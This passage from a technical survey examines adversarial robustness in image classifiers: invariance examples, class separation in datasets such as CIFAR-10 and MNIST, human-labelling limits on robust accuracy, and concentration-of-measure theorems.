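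Robustness does imply perfect generalisation. If a classifier is wrong at some point, every input within ρ of that point counts as a failure, because an attacker can move the input there. On a finite domain such as bit strings, an exact-in-the-ball risk of zero therefore means that the classifier is right about every input that occurs and every point within ρ of one. Perfect generalisation guarantees only that it is right about the inputs that occur, as the earlier classifier that switched at 1.01 instead of 2 shows.

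### Radii that are too large

A classifier can also err by keeping its label when the correct class changes. Suppose someone edits a handwritten 3 until people read it as a 5, and the classifier still labels it 3. If the edit is within the permitted perturbation size, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call the edited image an invariance adversarial example. They call the ordinary kind, in which the label changes although the class doesn't, a sensitivity adversarial example. The constant version counts the unchanged label in an invariance example as a success, while the exact version counts it as an error.

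The problem arises because perturbations with the same norm can differ in whether they change an image's class. Muthukumar and colleagues show a picture of a rose hip that is still recognisable after added noise, motion blur and altered saturation, each with an L-infinity size of 240/255. Another perturbation of the same size turns it into a picture of a different class. Let ε* be the distance from an image to the nearest image of another class. A classifier that keeps its label only up to ε* may still be wrong about larger, harmless changes, while one that keeps its label beyond ε* must be wrong about that nearest image. Tramèr and colleagues infer that robustness at a fixed norm cannot prevent both kinds of error. A perfect classifier makes neither, so their argument is an objection to using fixed-norm robustness as a training target, not a limit on what classifiers can do.

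A distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would remove the conflict. It would also solve the classification task, because with one labelled example of each class, one could label any new image correctly by finding the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues use this argument to prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

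Researchers tested the problem on MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1. An algorithm altered 100 digits by up to 0.4 in L-infinity distance, guided by similar-looking digits of other classes, and one of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. At least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new label for 37 per cent of the automated images and 88 per cent of the handmade ones.

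The researchers gave the same images to a network proved to have a robust accuracy of at least 87 per cent for perturbations up to 0.4. On the automated images, the network returned the original label 96 per cent of the time but agreed with people only 63 per cent of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12 per cent of the time. The proof was valid, but it established only constant-in-the-ball robustness. A perturbation of 0.4 is also very large, because at 0.5 an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier that assigns more than one label could then keep its original label on every image.

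Smaller perturbations caused the same problem. On images altered by up to 0.3 that people had relabelled, an undefended network agreed with people 33 per cent of the time. A network given adversarial training (training on images perturbed to cause errors) never agreed with them. These percentages are based on few images, because only 21 of the 100 automatically generated images had met the 70 per cent threshold. But in a separate series of networks, training against larger perturbations consistently led to less agreement with people. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already reported that robust training makes networks more vulnerable to this kind of example.

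Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because the test set contains no such images. MNIST digits are centred and tidy, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest that this makes irrelevant features predictive. The number of bright pixels, for instance, is a poor indicator of whether a digit is an 8 in general but a fairly good one within MNIST, and small changes to an image hardly affect the number.

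An artificial task illustrates the point precisely. One feature is always +1/2 or −1/2, and its sign is the correct label. Another is +1 or −1, and its sign nearly always matches the label in the cleaned-up training data but barely more often than chance in the world at large. A classifier that reads only the second feature is accurate on the training data, and its prediction stays the same under L-infinity perturbations of 0.99, but the correct label can change as soon as a perturbation exceeds 0.5. Training on varied data weakens such misleading features. On MNIST, adding small rotations and shifts during training brought robust networks closer to human judgement, but those trained against large perturbations still matched it less well than the undefended network did.

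Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tried training a network on both sensitivity and invariance examples. They measured invariance errors on 100 of the handmade digits from Tramèr and colleagues. Ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy on sensitivity examples from 0 to 88.9 per cent but lowered accuracy on invariance examples from 80.0 to 57.9 per cent. Training on both kinds gave 79.0 and 71.0 per cent. This is a better compromise, but accuracy was still lower on sensitivity examples than with ordinary adversarial training, and lower on invariance examples than with no adversarial training.

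Rauter and colleagues also found that the earlier algorithm often mislabelled the images it produced, so they asked ten people to label 500 of them. When they instead continued training an ordinary network with the algorithm's labels, the network's accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9 to 7.9 per cent. So even for handwritten digits, people had to supply the correct labels that the exact version requires.

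Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found the same problem on CIFAR-10 at the standard perturbation size of 8/255, which is much smaller than the sizes used on MNIST. They showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that about 10 per cent of all attacked images no longer fit their original label. For example, people no longer agreed that one picture of a horse showed a horse. The human study was small, and attacks on robust networks like theirs tend to produce images that confuse people too. A separate extrapolation from networks of different sizes also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90 per cent.

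Their best network had a robust accuracy of 74 per cent. On these estimates, about 10 of the 26 percentage points it lost come from perturbed images that people would not give the original label either. To score 100 per cent, a network would have to give those images the original label anyway.

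## Are the small radii of trained networks the unavoidable kind?

The partition argument shows that even a perfect classifier has inputs with tiny radii, but not that the photographs on which trained networks fail are among them. A photograph's radius is unavoidably small only if the true boundary passes close to it, so that some slightly altered version belongs to another class. If every version of a cat photograph within the perturbation size still shows a cat, a network that changes its answer on one of them has its boundary in the wrong place, and a better classifier would give the photograph a larger radius.

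### Distances between classes

Nobody can compute the distance from a photograph to the true boundary, but the distance to the nearest photograph of another class is easier to measure. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a data distribution r-separated if any two examples of different classes lie at least 2r apart. They tested this on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, in nine classes). For each training and test image, they measured the L-infinity distance to the nearest training image with a different label.

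| Collection | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

Two images with different labels can both withstand perturbations of a given size only if they are more than twice that size apart. All four datasets meet this condition. SVHN comes closest to failing, since its closest pair of differently labelled images is 0.094 apart and the required distance is 0.062. On CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance is 0.106, or about 27/255, which is more than three times the usual attack size of 8/255.

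These figures leave out a few images. One SVHN image appeared twice, labelled once as 1 and once as 5, and a third image was too noisy to use. Yang and colleagues removed these three from a training set of 73,257. In Restricted ImageNet, they removed three photographs that each appeared twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two noisy ones. When the same image has two labels, the smallest distance between classes is zero, and no classifier can label both copies correctly. Removing such errors is reasonable, but the original datasets were not r-separated for any positive r.

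### A classifier that keeps its boundary in the gaps

Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust up to r on r-separated data. Their proof uses a classifier that gives each input the label of the class whose support is nearest. The support of a class is the set of all inputs with that label that the distribution can produce.

Suppose an attacker moves an input x from the data, with label y, to a point x′ at a distance t less than r. Since x lies in the support of y, the distance from x′ to that support is at most t. Any point in the support of another class is at least 2r from x, so by the triangle inequality it is at least 2r − t from x′. Because t is less than r, 2r − t is greater than t, so the support of y is still the nearest and the label stays correct. Setting t to zero shows that the classifier is also right about every unperturbed input.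 At a distance of exactly r, two supports can be equally close to x′.

The classifier's scores also change slowly. Yang and colleagues divide the distance to each class by r and pick the class with the lowest score. For an input from the data, the correct class has a score of 0 and every other class has a score of at least 2. Moving the input by r changes each score by at most 1, so no other class can end up with a lower score than the correct one. The same kind of Lipschitz argument gives certified radii for networks.

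The theorem is compatible with the partition argument because the two concern different inputs. In the earlier example, the inputs are numbers from 0 to 4, and data occur only from 0 to 1 (label A) and from 3 to 4 (label B). The supports are 2 apart, so r is 1. The nearest-support classifier switches at 2, which gives every input in the data a radius of at least 1. Repeated halving still finds inputs, such as 1.999, that have tiny radii, but they all lie in the gap, where the distribution produces no inputs, so the boundary mass for any distance below 1 is zero. An attacker who can submit any number can submit 1.999, but robust accuracy covers only perturbations of inputs in the data.

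Nobody knows the supports of real image classes, so the nearest-support classifier can't be used in practice. To find out whether an ordinary network could have a suitable boundary, Yang and colleagues trained standard networks with access to the test images. The CIFAR-10 network reached 100 per cent accuracy and 99.99 per cent robust accuracy at a radius of 0.031. The robust accuracies on MNIST and SVHN were 99.98 and 99.90 per cent. If the attack is reliable, these scores show that such networks can represent a boundary that stays clear of nearly all these images. They don't predict performance on new images, because training included the test images and their labels.

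Adversarial training on the CIFAR-10 training images alone gave a robust accuracy of about 93 per cent on those images but only 43.5 per cent on the test images. The network had learned to keep its boundary away from photographs it had seen, but it did this less well for new ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, helped somewhat. With the best method in the comparison, dropout raised robust accuracy on the test images from 48.6 to 52.3 per cent.

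### What the distances leave open

The theorem concerns supports, whereas the table describes finite samples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since they found none between the test and training images. However, their control experiment shows that a finite sample can easily meet the separation requirement, even with random labels. When they randomly relabelled the CIFAR-10 images, the two smallest distances fell to 0.125 and 0.098, still well above the required 0.062. The average distance from a training image to its nearest neighbour with another label fell only from 0.479 to 0.476.

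So CIFAR-10 would count as separated at the usual attack size even if its labels were meaningless. Much of the separation arises because 50,000 images are spread very thinly over 3,072 dimensions. The real labels also contribute, nearly doubling the smallest distance between training images with different labels. On SVHN, random labels reduced that distance to 0.012, which is too small to count as separated.

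A larger gap in the argument is that the distance to the nearest photograph of another class is only an upper bound on the distance to the true boundary. Somewhere on the line segment between a photograph of a deer and one of a horse, the image stops being a deer. That point may be much closer to the deer photograph than the horse photograph is, and may not match any photograph anyone has taken.

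In MNIST, half the smallest distance between digits with different labels is about 0.37, so some classifier keeps the original label of every digit in the collection under all perturbations up to 0.3. But in an experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, people gave new labels to some digits altered by no more than 0.3. A classifier that kept the original labels would be wrong about those images. The theorem guarantees that the classifier's label stays constant in a ball around each data point, but not that the label is correct throughout the ball.

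Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, looked for closer points by blending images. For each training image, they took the nearest images from each other class, as many as the input has dimensions, and found the weighted average of these that was closest to the original. In L2, the smallest distance between two CIFAR-10 images of different classes was 2.75, so balls of radius 1.38 around them would just touch. The smallest distance from an image to a weighted average was 0.58, which they treat as the largest usable perturbation size. SVHN showed the same pattern. On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, the averages were further away than half the nearest-neighbour distance, so the usable size did not shrink.

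Whether 0.58 is a real limit depends on what the averages look like, because a weighted average of many dog images may not show a dog. Kienitz and colleagues inspected the CIFAR-10 averages and found that most were heavily blurred versions of the original image, with no recognisable object. Requiring a classifier to give such a blur the original label amounts to training it on a doubtful label, but the blur isn't an example of the other class either. Close averages are also uncommon, since only 132 of the 450,000 combinations of an image and another class had one within 1.38.

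The limit may still matter for the usual L-infinity attacks. An L2 perturbation of 0.58, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each by about 0.010, a third of the standard perturbation size of 8/255, so some of the blurred images may lie within that size. Kienitz and colleagues also trained networks on a larger set of 26,608 averages, each closer to its original image than half the distance from that image to its nearest neighbour. Test accuracy fell when the averages were given the original image's label. With the other class's label, it rose on CIFAR-10 but fell on SVHN, so the experiment doesn't settle what the correct labels are.

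### The class regions of trained networks

The distances between photographs don't depend on any network. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined the networks' own class regions, starting with an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78 per cent accuracy and 0 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255.

For each class, they sampled the inputs to which the network gave that class a probability above 0.9. Each sample began as an image of random noise. An algorithm then altered it step by step to raise the probability of the chosen class, and stopped once the probability passed 0.9. To describe how widely the samples spread, Salvatore and colleagues used the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the ratio is

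(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ².

Variances of 4, 4 and 0 give 64/32 = 2, because the samples spread equally in two directions and not at all in the third. Equal variances in all 3,072 directions give 3,072.

The network's confident class regions had a ratio of about 3,060, while CIFAR-10 photographs of a single class had a ratio of about 10. A second estimate, based on each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the network confidently accepts vastly more images as cats than people would. They argue that the cat region fills so much of the input space that a photograph of anything else lies very close to it.

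This predicts that robust networks have class regions of lower dimension. The researchers compared 18 networks, from the ordinary one to some of the most robust available, and found the expected correlation, although nobody had trained the networks to lower this number. A network with 43 per cent robust accuracy had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, depending on the class, while the most robust networks averaged about 250. Nearly all the samples looked like noise, but in a network with 71 per cent robust accuracy, samples of horses, dogs and deer were recognisable. The ratios for those classes were between 80 and 140.

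"Dimension" here means the participation ratio, which describes the spread of the samples. In the usual geometric sense, every confident class region has all 3,072 dimensions, even in a robust network. This is because the network's probabilities vary continuously, so any input with a probability above 0.9 has a small ball around it in which the probability is also above 0.9.

The sampling method also affects the result. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change to a noise image, the finished sample is still almost pure noise and has the spread of noise. For N samples of pure noise in D dimensions, the estimated ratio is about D/(1 + D/N), which is below D because chance makes the measured variances uneven. With the million samples used here, the ratio is about 3,063 for 3,072 dimensions and about 130,800 for ImageNet pictures, which have 150,528 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues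 report just over 130,000 for an ordinary ImageNet network.

The very high ratios are therefore roughly what noise alone would give. They show that a slight change to a noise image is enough to make an ordinary network confident that the image belongs to any chosen class, but they don't separately measure the shape of the class region. The paper's second finding is that the distance from a random image to a class region grows as the ratio falls. This partly follows from how the ratio is measured, because samples that end far from their starting noise no longer spread like noise.

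The comparison with people is also limited, because the ratio of 10 describes the photographs in CIFAR-10, and people can also recognise a cat under heavy noise or in false colours. The nearest-neighbour estimates for networks are only lower bounds, since they were still rising at a million samples, roughly with the logarithm of the sample size, although the order of the networks stayed the same. The correlation also does not show that a lower dimension causes robustness. Adversarial training pushes other class regions away from the training images, which could lower the ratio as a side effect.

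Salvatore and colleagues support the causal claim with a simplified model in which the class region is an ellipsoid. The squared L2 distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072. The final distance is therefore about 7, but changing every number in the image by 8/255 moves it an L2 distance of only 1.74. The model reproduces the trend but does not explain why such small attacks succeed.

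The study still bears on where the networks' boundaries lie, because it found regions that no true boundary could explain. Starting from photographs instead of noise gave similar, slightly smaller distances, so an ordinary network also has a confident truck region close to photographs that show no truck. In a test on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, the inputs matching a string of random letters were spread as widely as those matching "a photo of a bedroom".

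### How much of the remaining failure is unavoidable?

Robust networks provide more direct evidence. Bunzel's 98 CIFAR-10 models, taken from the public leaderboard RobustBench, had an average robust accuracy of 53.44 per cent at 8/255, and the best model reached 75.28 per cent. If the attacks missed little, the best model classifies about three quarters of the test photographs correctly with a radius of at least 8/255. An ordinary network with a robust accuracy of zero fails on all of these photographs, so its failures on them are avoidable.

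Progress beyond that level has been slow. All 98 models date from 2024 or earlier, although Bunzel's comparison appeared in July 2026. The leading model is the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, modified after training. The unmodified network scored 73.71 per cent. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes the modification, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. It raised robust accuracy from 76.36 to 78.21 per cent under a 50-step attack, which is less demanding than the leaderboard's. Ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.05 points.

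To estimate how much of the remaining failure is unavoidable, one has to ask people what the attacked images show. Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images that their network got wrong. The network mislabelled about 630 of the photographs even without an attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, labelled the attacked images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

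The data support several estimates:

| What counts as unavoidable | Percentage points | Share of the network's 26.3-point shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Most people and the network name the same wrong class | 2.8 | 11% |
| Too few raters recognise the original class | 7.3 | 28% |
| All errors by the average person | 9.5 | 36% |

The figure of about 10 per cent given earlier comes from the highest estimate, which assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. This gives the average person an accuracy of 90.46 per cent. The 10 per cent includes errors that the attack did not cause, since people also misread some of the unaltered photographs, which are only 32 pixels wide. Their accuracy was 25 per cent lower on the attacked versions than on the originals, which suggests that the attack itself accounts for about 6 points.

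For the middle estimate, the researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four raters named the original class, or if one named it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39 per cent of those, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. These images, about 280 in all, give the lowest estimate and are the clearest evidence that a perturbation crossed a true boundary. The other invalid images showed no clear object, so the original label was doubtful, but no other label was clearly right.

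An altered image that really shows another class limits the photograph's radius under any classifier that labels both correctly, even if the attack was designed for one particular network. The lowest estimate may be too low, because the attack searched for images that fool the network rather than images that change class. A search for images that people see as another class might find more of them, including some near photographs on which the network succeeded. But the panel was only three colleagues, and a larger one might recognise objects that they missed.

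Even after the researchers removed the 727 invalid images, the network scored 79.49 per cent on the rest, about 17 points below the estimated 96.46 per cent for the average person. The remaining images all still fit their original label by the study's rule.

The predicted plateau near 90 per cent is weaker evidence of an unavoidable limit. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula in which a network's loss, a measure of its errors during training and testing, is the sum of three terms. One term shrinks as the network grows, another shrinks as the training data grow, and the third is a constant they estimated at 0.48. They converted loss to robust accuracy with a straight line, 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss, which gives 89.8 per cent when only the constant remains. A second formula put the constant at 0.52, which the same line converts to about 87 per cent. Both formulas describe one family of networks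 under one training method, and both extrapolate from networks that scored far below 90 per cent. The constant could reflect a limit of that method as well as one set by the images.

Using the formula, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that removing the avoidable failures by scaling up the same method, and so matching human performance, would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. That is roughly 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the specialised processors available in 2024.

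## Does high dimension force most inputs close to a boundary?

The halving proof shows that some inputs lie arbitrarily close to a boundary, but not that an input drawn from the data is likely to. That stronger claim comes from a group of theorems, most from 2018, that rely on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. In a concentrated distribution, any set with a substantial share of the probability has nearly all the remaining probability within a short distance of it. If everything outside the cat region forms such a set, nearly every input in the cat region is a short distance from inputs with a different label.

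### The Gaussian case

The standard Gaussian distribution allows an exact calculation. Each of an input's n numbers comes independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(z) is the probability that one such number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. Enlarging a set by t means adding every point within L2 distance t of it. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓ_p-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, state the classical result: enlarging a set of probability p by t gives a set of probability at least

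Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + t).

This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. In the oldest isoperimetric inequality, for shapes in the plane, a disc has the shortest perimeter for its area. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains that in the Gaussian version, the sets that grow least are half-spaces, each made up of everything on one side of a flat surface.

Suppose a classifier has two class regions, A and B, each with probability 1/2. Since Φ⁻¹(1/2) is 0, enlarging B by t gives a set of probability at least Φ(t). B itself accounts for 1/2 of that, so inputs in A within t of B have probability at least Φ(t) − 1/2. The same holds for inputs in B within t of A. The boundary mass for distance t is therefore at least

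2Φ(t) − 1,

which is 68 per cent at t = 1 and 95 per cent at t = 2. At least half of all inputs have a radius of 0.67 or less.

The dimension n does not appear in this formula, but it affects how far apart the inputs are. Gaussian inputs in many dimensions lie close to a sphere of radius √n, and two random points on that sphere are about √2 times its radius apart, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, two random inputs are therefore about 78 apart, while most inputs are within 1 of the boundary. In one dimension, two random inputs are only about 1.1 apart on average, so a distance of 1 is not small by comparison.

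A flat boundary through the centre attains the bound, because each input's radius is then the absolute value of a single Gaussian number. Any other boundary that divides the probability equally has at least as many inputs near it. The calculation does not use the correct labels, so it also applies to the perfect classifier. If the correct labels split Gaussian inputs into two equally likely classes, the perfect classifier has a radius of at most 1 on at least 68 per cent of them. With ten equally likely classes, the same method gives at least 89 per cent.

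### Distance to a boundary or to an error

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, extend this calculation to images. They assume that a generative model makes every image by passing d random Gaussian numbers through a smooth function. In the simplest version, moving the list of numbers by t moves the image by at most Lt, for some constant L. If no class has more than half the probability, the share of images within η of a differently labelled image is at least

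1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L this is 83 per cent. When the images are scaled to a typical length of about √d, the distance 2L is small whenever L is much smaller than √d. The differently labelled image comes from the same generator, so it is as realistic as the original.

The theorem bounds the distance to a boundary, so it applies to a perfect classifier and would also apply to human vision. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people resist small perturbations of natural images, then no smooth generator with many random inputs can describe those images.

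*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) covers a much wider range of distributions, but its main theorem bounds the distance to an *error*. The proof starts with the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong and enlarges it by adding nearby inputs. If the set has a probability of 1 per cent, a first enlargement raises this to at least half, and a second raises it to nearly 1. For lists of n independent entries, such as random bits, an attacker need only change a number of entries proportional to √n. The theorem does not apply to a perfect classifier, which has no errors, but the same argument works if a class region replaces the error set.

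In the Gaussian case, if a classifier has a 1 per cent error rate, at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error. That distance rises to only 4.75 at an error rate of one in a million, but becomes infinite at zero.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied this contrast on an artificial task. Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must identify which one. They trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that stayed on the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. They also proved that, for a fixed error rate on this task, the average distance to the nearest error shrinks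 in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the dimension.

A perfect classifier for this task can be robust. If it switches labels at distance 1.15 from the centre, every input in the data has a robustness radius of 0.15, in any number of dimensions. A simpler network learned a perfect boundary with unlimited training points, but had adversarial errors again when trained on a million. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* points out that nearest-neighbour classification fails on this task because a point on the outer sphere is usually about 1.84 from other outer points but only 1.64 from inner ones.

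Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, bound the distance to a boundary for inputs spread over a sphere or a cube. The cube contains all images with brightness values from 0 to 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube, and let U be the highest probability density of that class, where a uniform distribution over the whole cube has density 1. The share of the class that the classifier either mislabels or places within L2 distance ε of another label is at least

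1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects an error in the original theorem, which has 2π in the exponent. For a class spread evenly over half the cube, U is 2, so at least 98.6 per cent of its inputs are within a distance of 1 from the boundary. For comparison, two random points in a 3,072-dimensional cube are about 22.6 apart.

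| Theorem | Assumption | What lies close to most inputs | Covers a perfect classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth generator makes the data from Gaussian numbers | A boundary | Yes |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Classes spread over a sphere or cube with limited density | A boundary | Yes |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Concentrated distribution | An error | No |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Two spheres with the same centre | An error | No |

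Similar geometry applies to some untrained networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses an inequality about rotations to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples.

The theorems depend heavily on the norm. In the earlier example of the square cut at x₁ = 0.5, if each input has 3,072 numbers instead of two, its radius is still |x₁ − 0.5|, which is at most 0.5. That is small next to the typical L2 distance of 22.6 between inputs, but not next to their typical L-infinity distance, which is close to 1. The higher dimension in this example moves inputs away from each other, but no closer to the boundary, and it does so only in norms that add up changes over many numbers. Consistent with this, Shafahi and colleagues find that their cube theorem gives a weak bound under L-infinity,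 and that some examples nearly match it.

### Why random noise rarely changes the label

A classifier can have small radii nearly everywhere and still assign the same labels under heavy random noise. Suppose the boundary near an input is flat and lies at distance r. The shortest perturbation that changes the label is perpendicular to the boundary. A random direction in d dimensions is almost at right angles to that path, so only about 1/√d of the noise's length lies along it. To change the label, the noise must therefore be about √d times as long as r, which is 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image.

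Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove this up to constant factors and extend it to boundaries that curve only slightly. They also show that an attacker who can choose the best perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace needs one of length about r√(d/m). If m is 1 per cent of d, that perturbation is only ten times as long as the shortest one in the full space, and may still be invisible in a large image.

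Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove that the chance of random noise pushing an input across a nearby flat boundary falls exponentially with the dimension. In 3,072 dimensions, the chance is roughly one in 70 million when the noise is ten times as long as the distance r to the boundary. They also tested trained networks by attacking each image to find a small perturbation that changed its label, then trying 2,000 random perturbations drawn from a ball several times that size.

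On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on a median of 90 per cent of test images across several two-class networks. Among those images, at least one of 2,000 random perturbations changed the label for 0.17 per cent when the perturbations were drawn from a ball twice the size of the attack, 2.6 per cent at five times the size and 41 per cent at ten times. Two networks for the much larger ImageNet pictures were far less sensitive to random noise. Attacks succeeded on 94 and 97 per cent of images, but random perturbations up to ten times as large changed the label for only 2.5 and 1.4 per cent of those.

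The 41 per cent is far more than a flat boundary would produce, since 2,000 tries, each with a one in 70 million chance, would almost never succeed. Either the boundaries curve considerably over such distances, or the attacks missed shorter perturbations and overstated the radii. The comparison still shows that sampling noise is a poor way to look for small radii. Training on noisy images left the CIFAR-10 networks about as easy to attack and considerably less accurate.

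But when noise does cause errors, shorter perturbations must cause them too. Suppose Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value causes an error on 1 per cent of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image. The noise has a length of about 5.5, but by the isoperimetric inequality at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error.

### Data that occupy a small part of the space

The theorems that cover a perfect classifier assume that each class spreads over much of the space, or that a smooth generator produces it from a Gaussian. Classes of photographs may not meet either assumption. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, which is true of very few points in the cube. If a class occupies a tiny part of the cube, its density U is enormous, and the lower bound of Shafahi and colleagues becomes negative, which makes it uninformative.

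Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that robustness in fact requires data of this kind. For a class to be robust at distance ε, nearly all its inputs must lie in the part of the class region that is more than ε from the edge. In high dimensions, that part has almost no volume. A ball of radius 1 with a layer of thickness ε removed has (1 − ε)ⁿ of its original volume. At ε = 0.01 and n = 3,072, less than one part in ten trillion is left. Pal and colleagues show that no other shape inside the unit ball keeps a larger share. A robust classifier can therefore exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in an exponentially small volume. Such a distribution is *localised*. (Their own word is "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure has the opposite effect on robustness.)

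Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small volume. Pal and colleagues prove that one exists if the small sets that hold the classes stay nearly disjoint when enlarged by 2ε. This condition loosens r-separation by allowing a small share of inputs to violate it.

The example uses a sphere of radius 1. Points in the first class are distributed around one pole, with their distance from it uniform between 0 and 0.1. The second class is uniform over the rest of the sphere. A flat cut at distance 0.1 from the pole separates the classes perfectly. Under perturbations of 0.01, this classifier fails on the tenth of the first class nearest the cut. In high dimensions it fails on almost none of the second class, because nearly all of a sphere's surface is close to the equator, far from the cut. If the two classes are equally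 common, robust accuracy is about 95 per cent. The sphere theorem gives no bound here, because the density of the first class grows without limit towards the pole.

### Measurements on image collections

Researchers can test directly whether a collection of images is concentrated by searching for a set that contains a given share of the images and takes in as few more as possible when enlarged. If they find a set that takes in few more, the data are not concentrated at that scale. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, built such sets from boxes and balls. On CIFAR-10, their best set contained 5.9 per cent of the test images, and 18.1 per cent after they enlarged it by 8/255 in L-infinity distance.

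Prescott and colleagues searched among half-spaces instead and found sets that grow much less. As a check, they applied the method to Gaussian data with 784 numbers per input. It found a set holding half the data that grew to 84.18 per cent, where the theoretical minimum was 84.13. On images they found the following:

| Collection | L-infinity enlargement | Share of test images before | Share after |
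|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.25% | 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 5.24% | 8.01% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 5.23% | 5.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.22% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.19% | 7.34% |

A classifier that mislabelled exactly the CIFAR-10 images in this set would have an ordinary error of 5.2 per cent and an exact-in-the-ball risk of only 6.3 per cent at 8/255. A classifier with 5 per cent error therefore need not be fragile on these images. It is unknown whether any training method could produce such a classifier. Mahloujifar and colleagues found similar results for L2 distance, where a CIFAR-10 set grew from 5.1 to 6.6 per cent when expanded by 0.98.

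A theorem by Prescott and colleagues suggests why images are much less concentrated than standard Gaussian inputs. If Gaussian data vary more in some directions than in others, the isoperimetric inequality divides the L2 distance t by the largest standard deviation in any direction. If the standard deviation is 10 in one direction, a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to that direction grows from 50 to 54 per cent of the probability when enlarged by 1. Images vary a great deal in a few directions because their pixels tend to change together.

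These measurements remove a reason to expect small radii, but they do not show that the radii can be large, because the slowly growing sets may be unrelated to the classes. For example, dark and bright photographs might be easy to separate robustly even if cats and dogs are not. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore argues that an estimate of the limits of robustness must take the labels into account.

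### Adding pixels

Shafahi and colleagues also asked whether more pixels make a task harder in principle. They replaced each MNIST pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. The L2 distance within which adversarial examples are unavoidable then grows by exactly the factor b, and so does the L2 norm of every image, so the relative difficulty stays the same. Networks without adversarial training nevertheless became easier to fool on the larger images. CIFAR-10 images were much easier to attack than MNIST digits enlarged to a similar number of values, and Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs.

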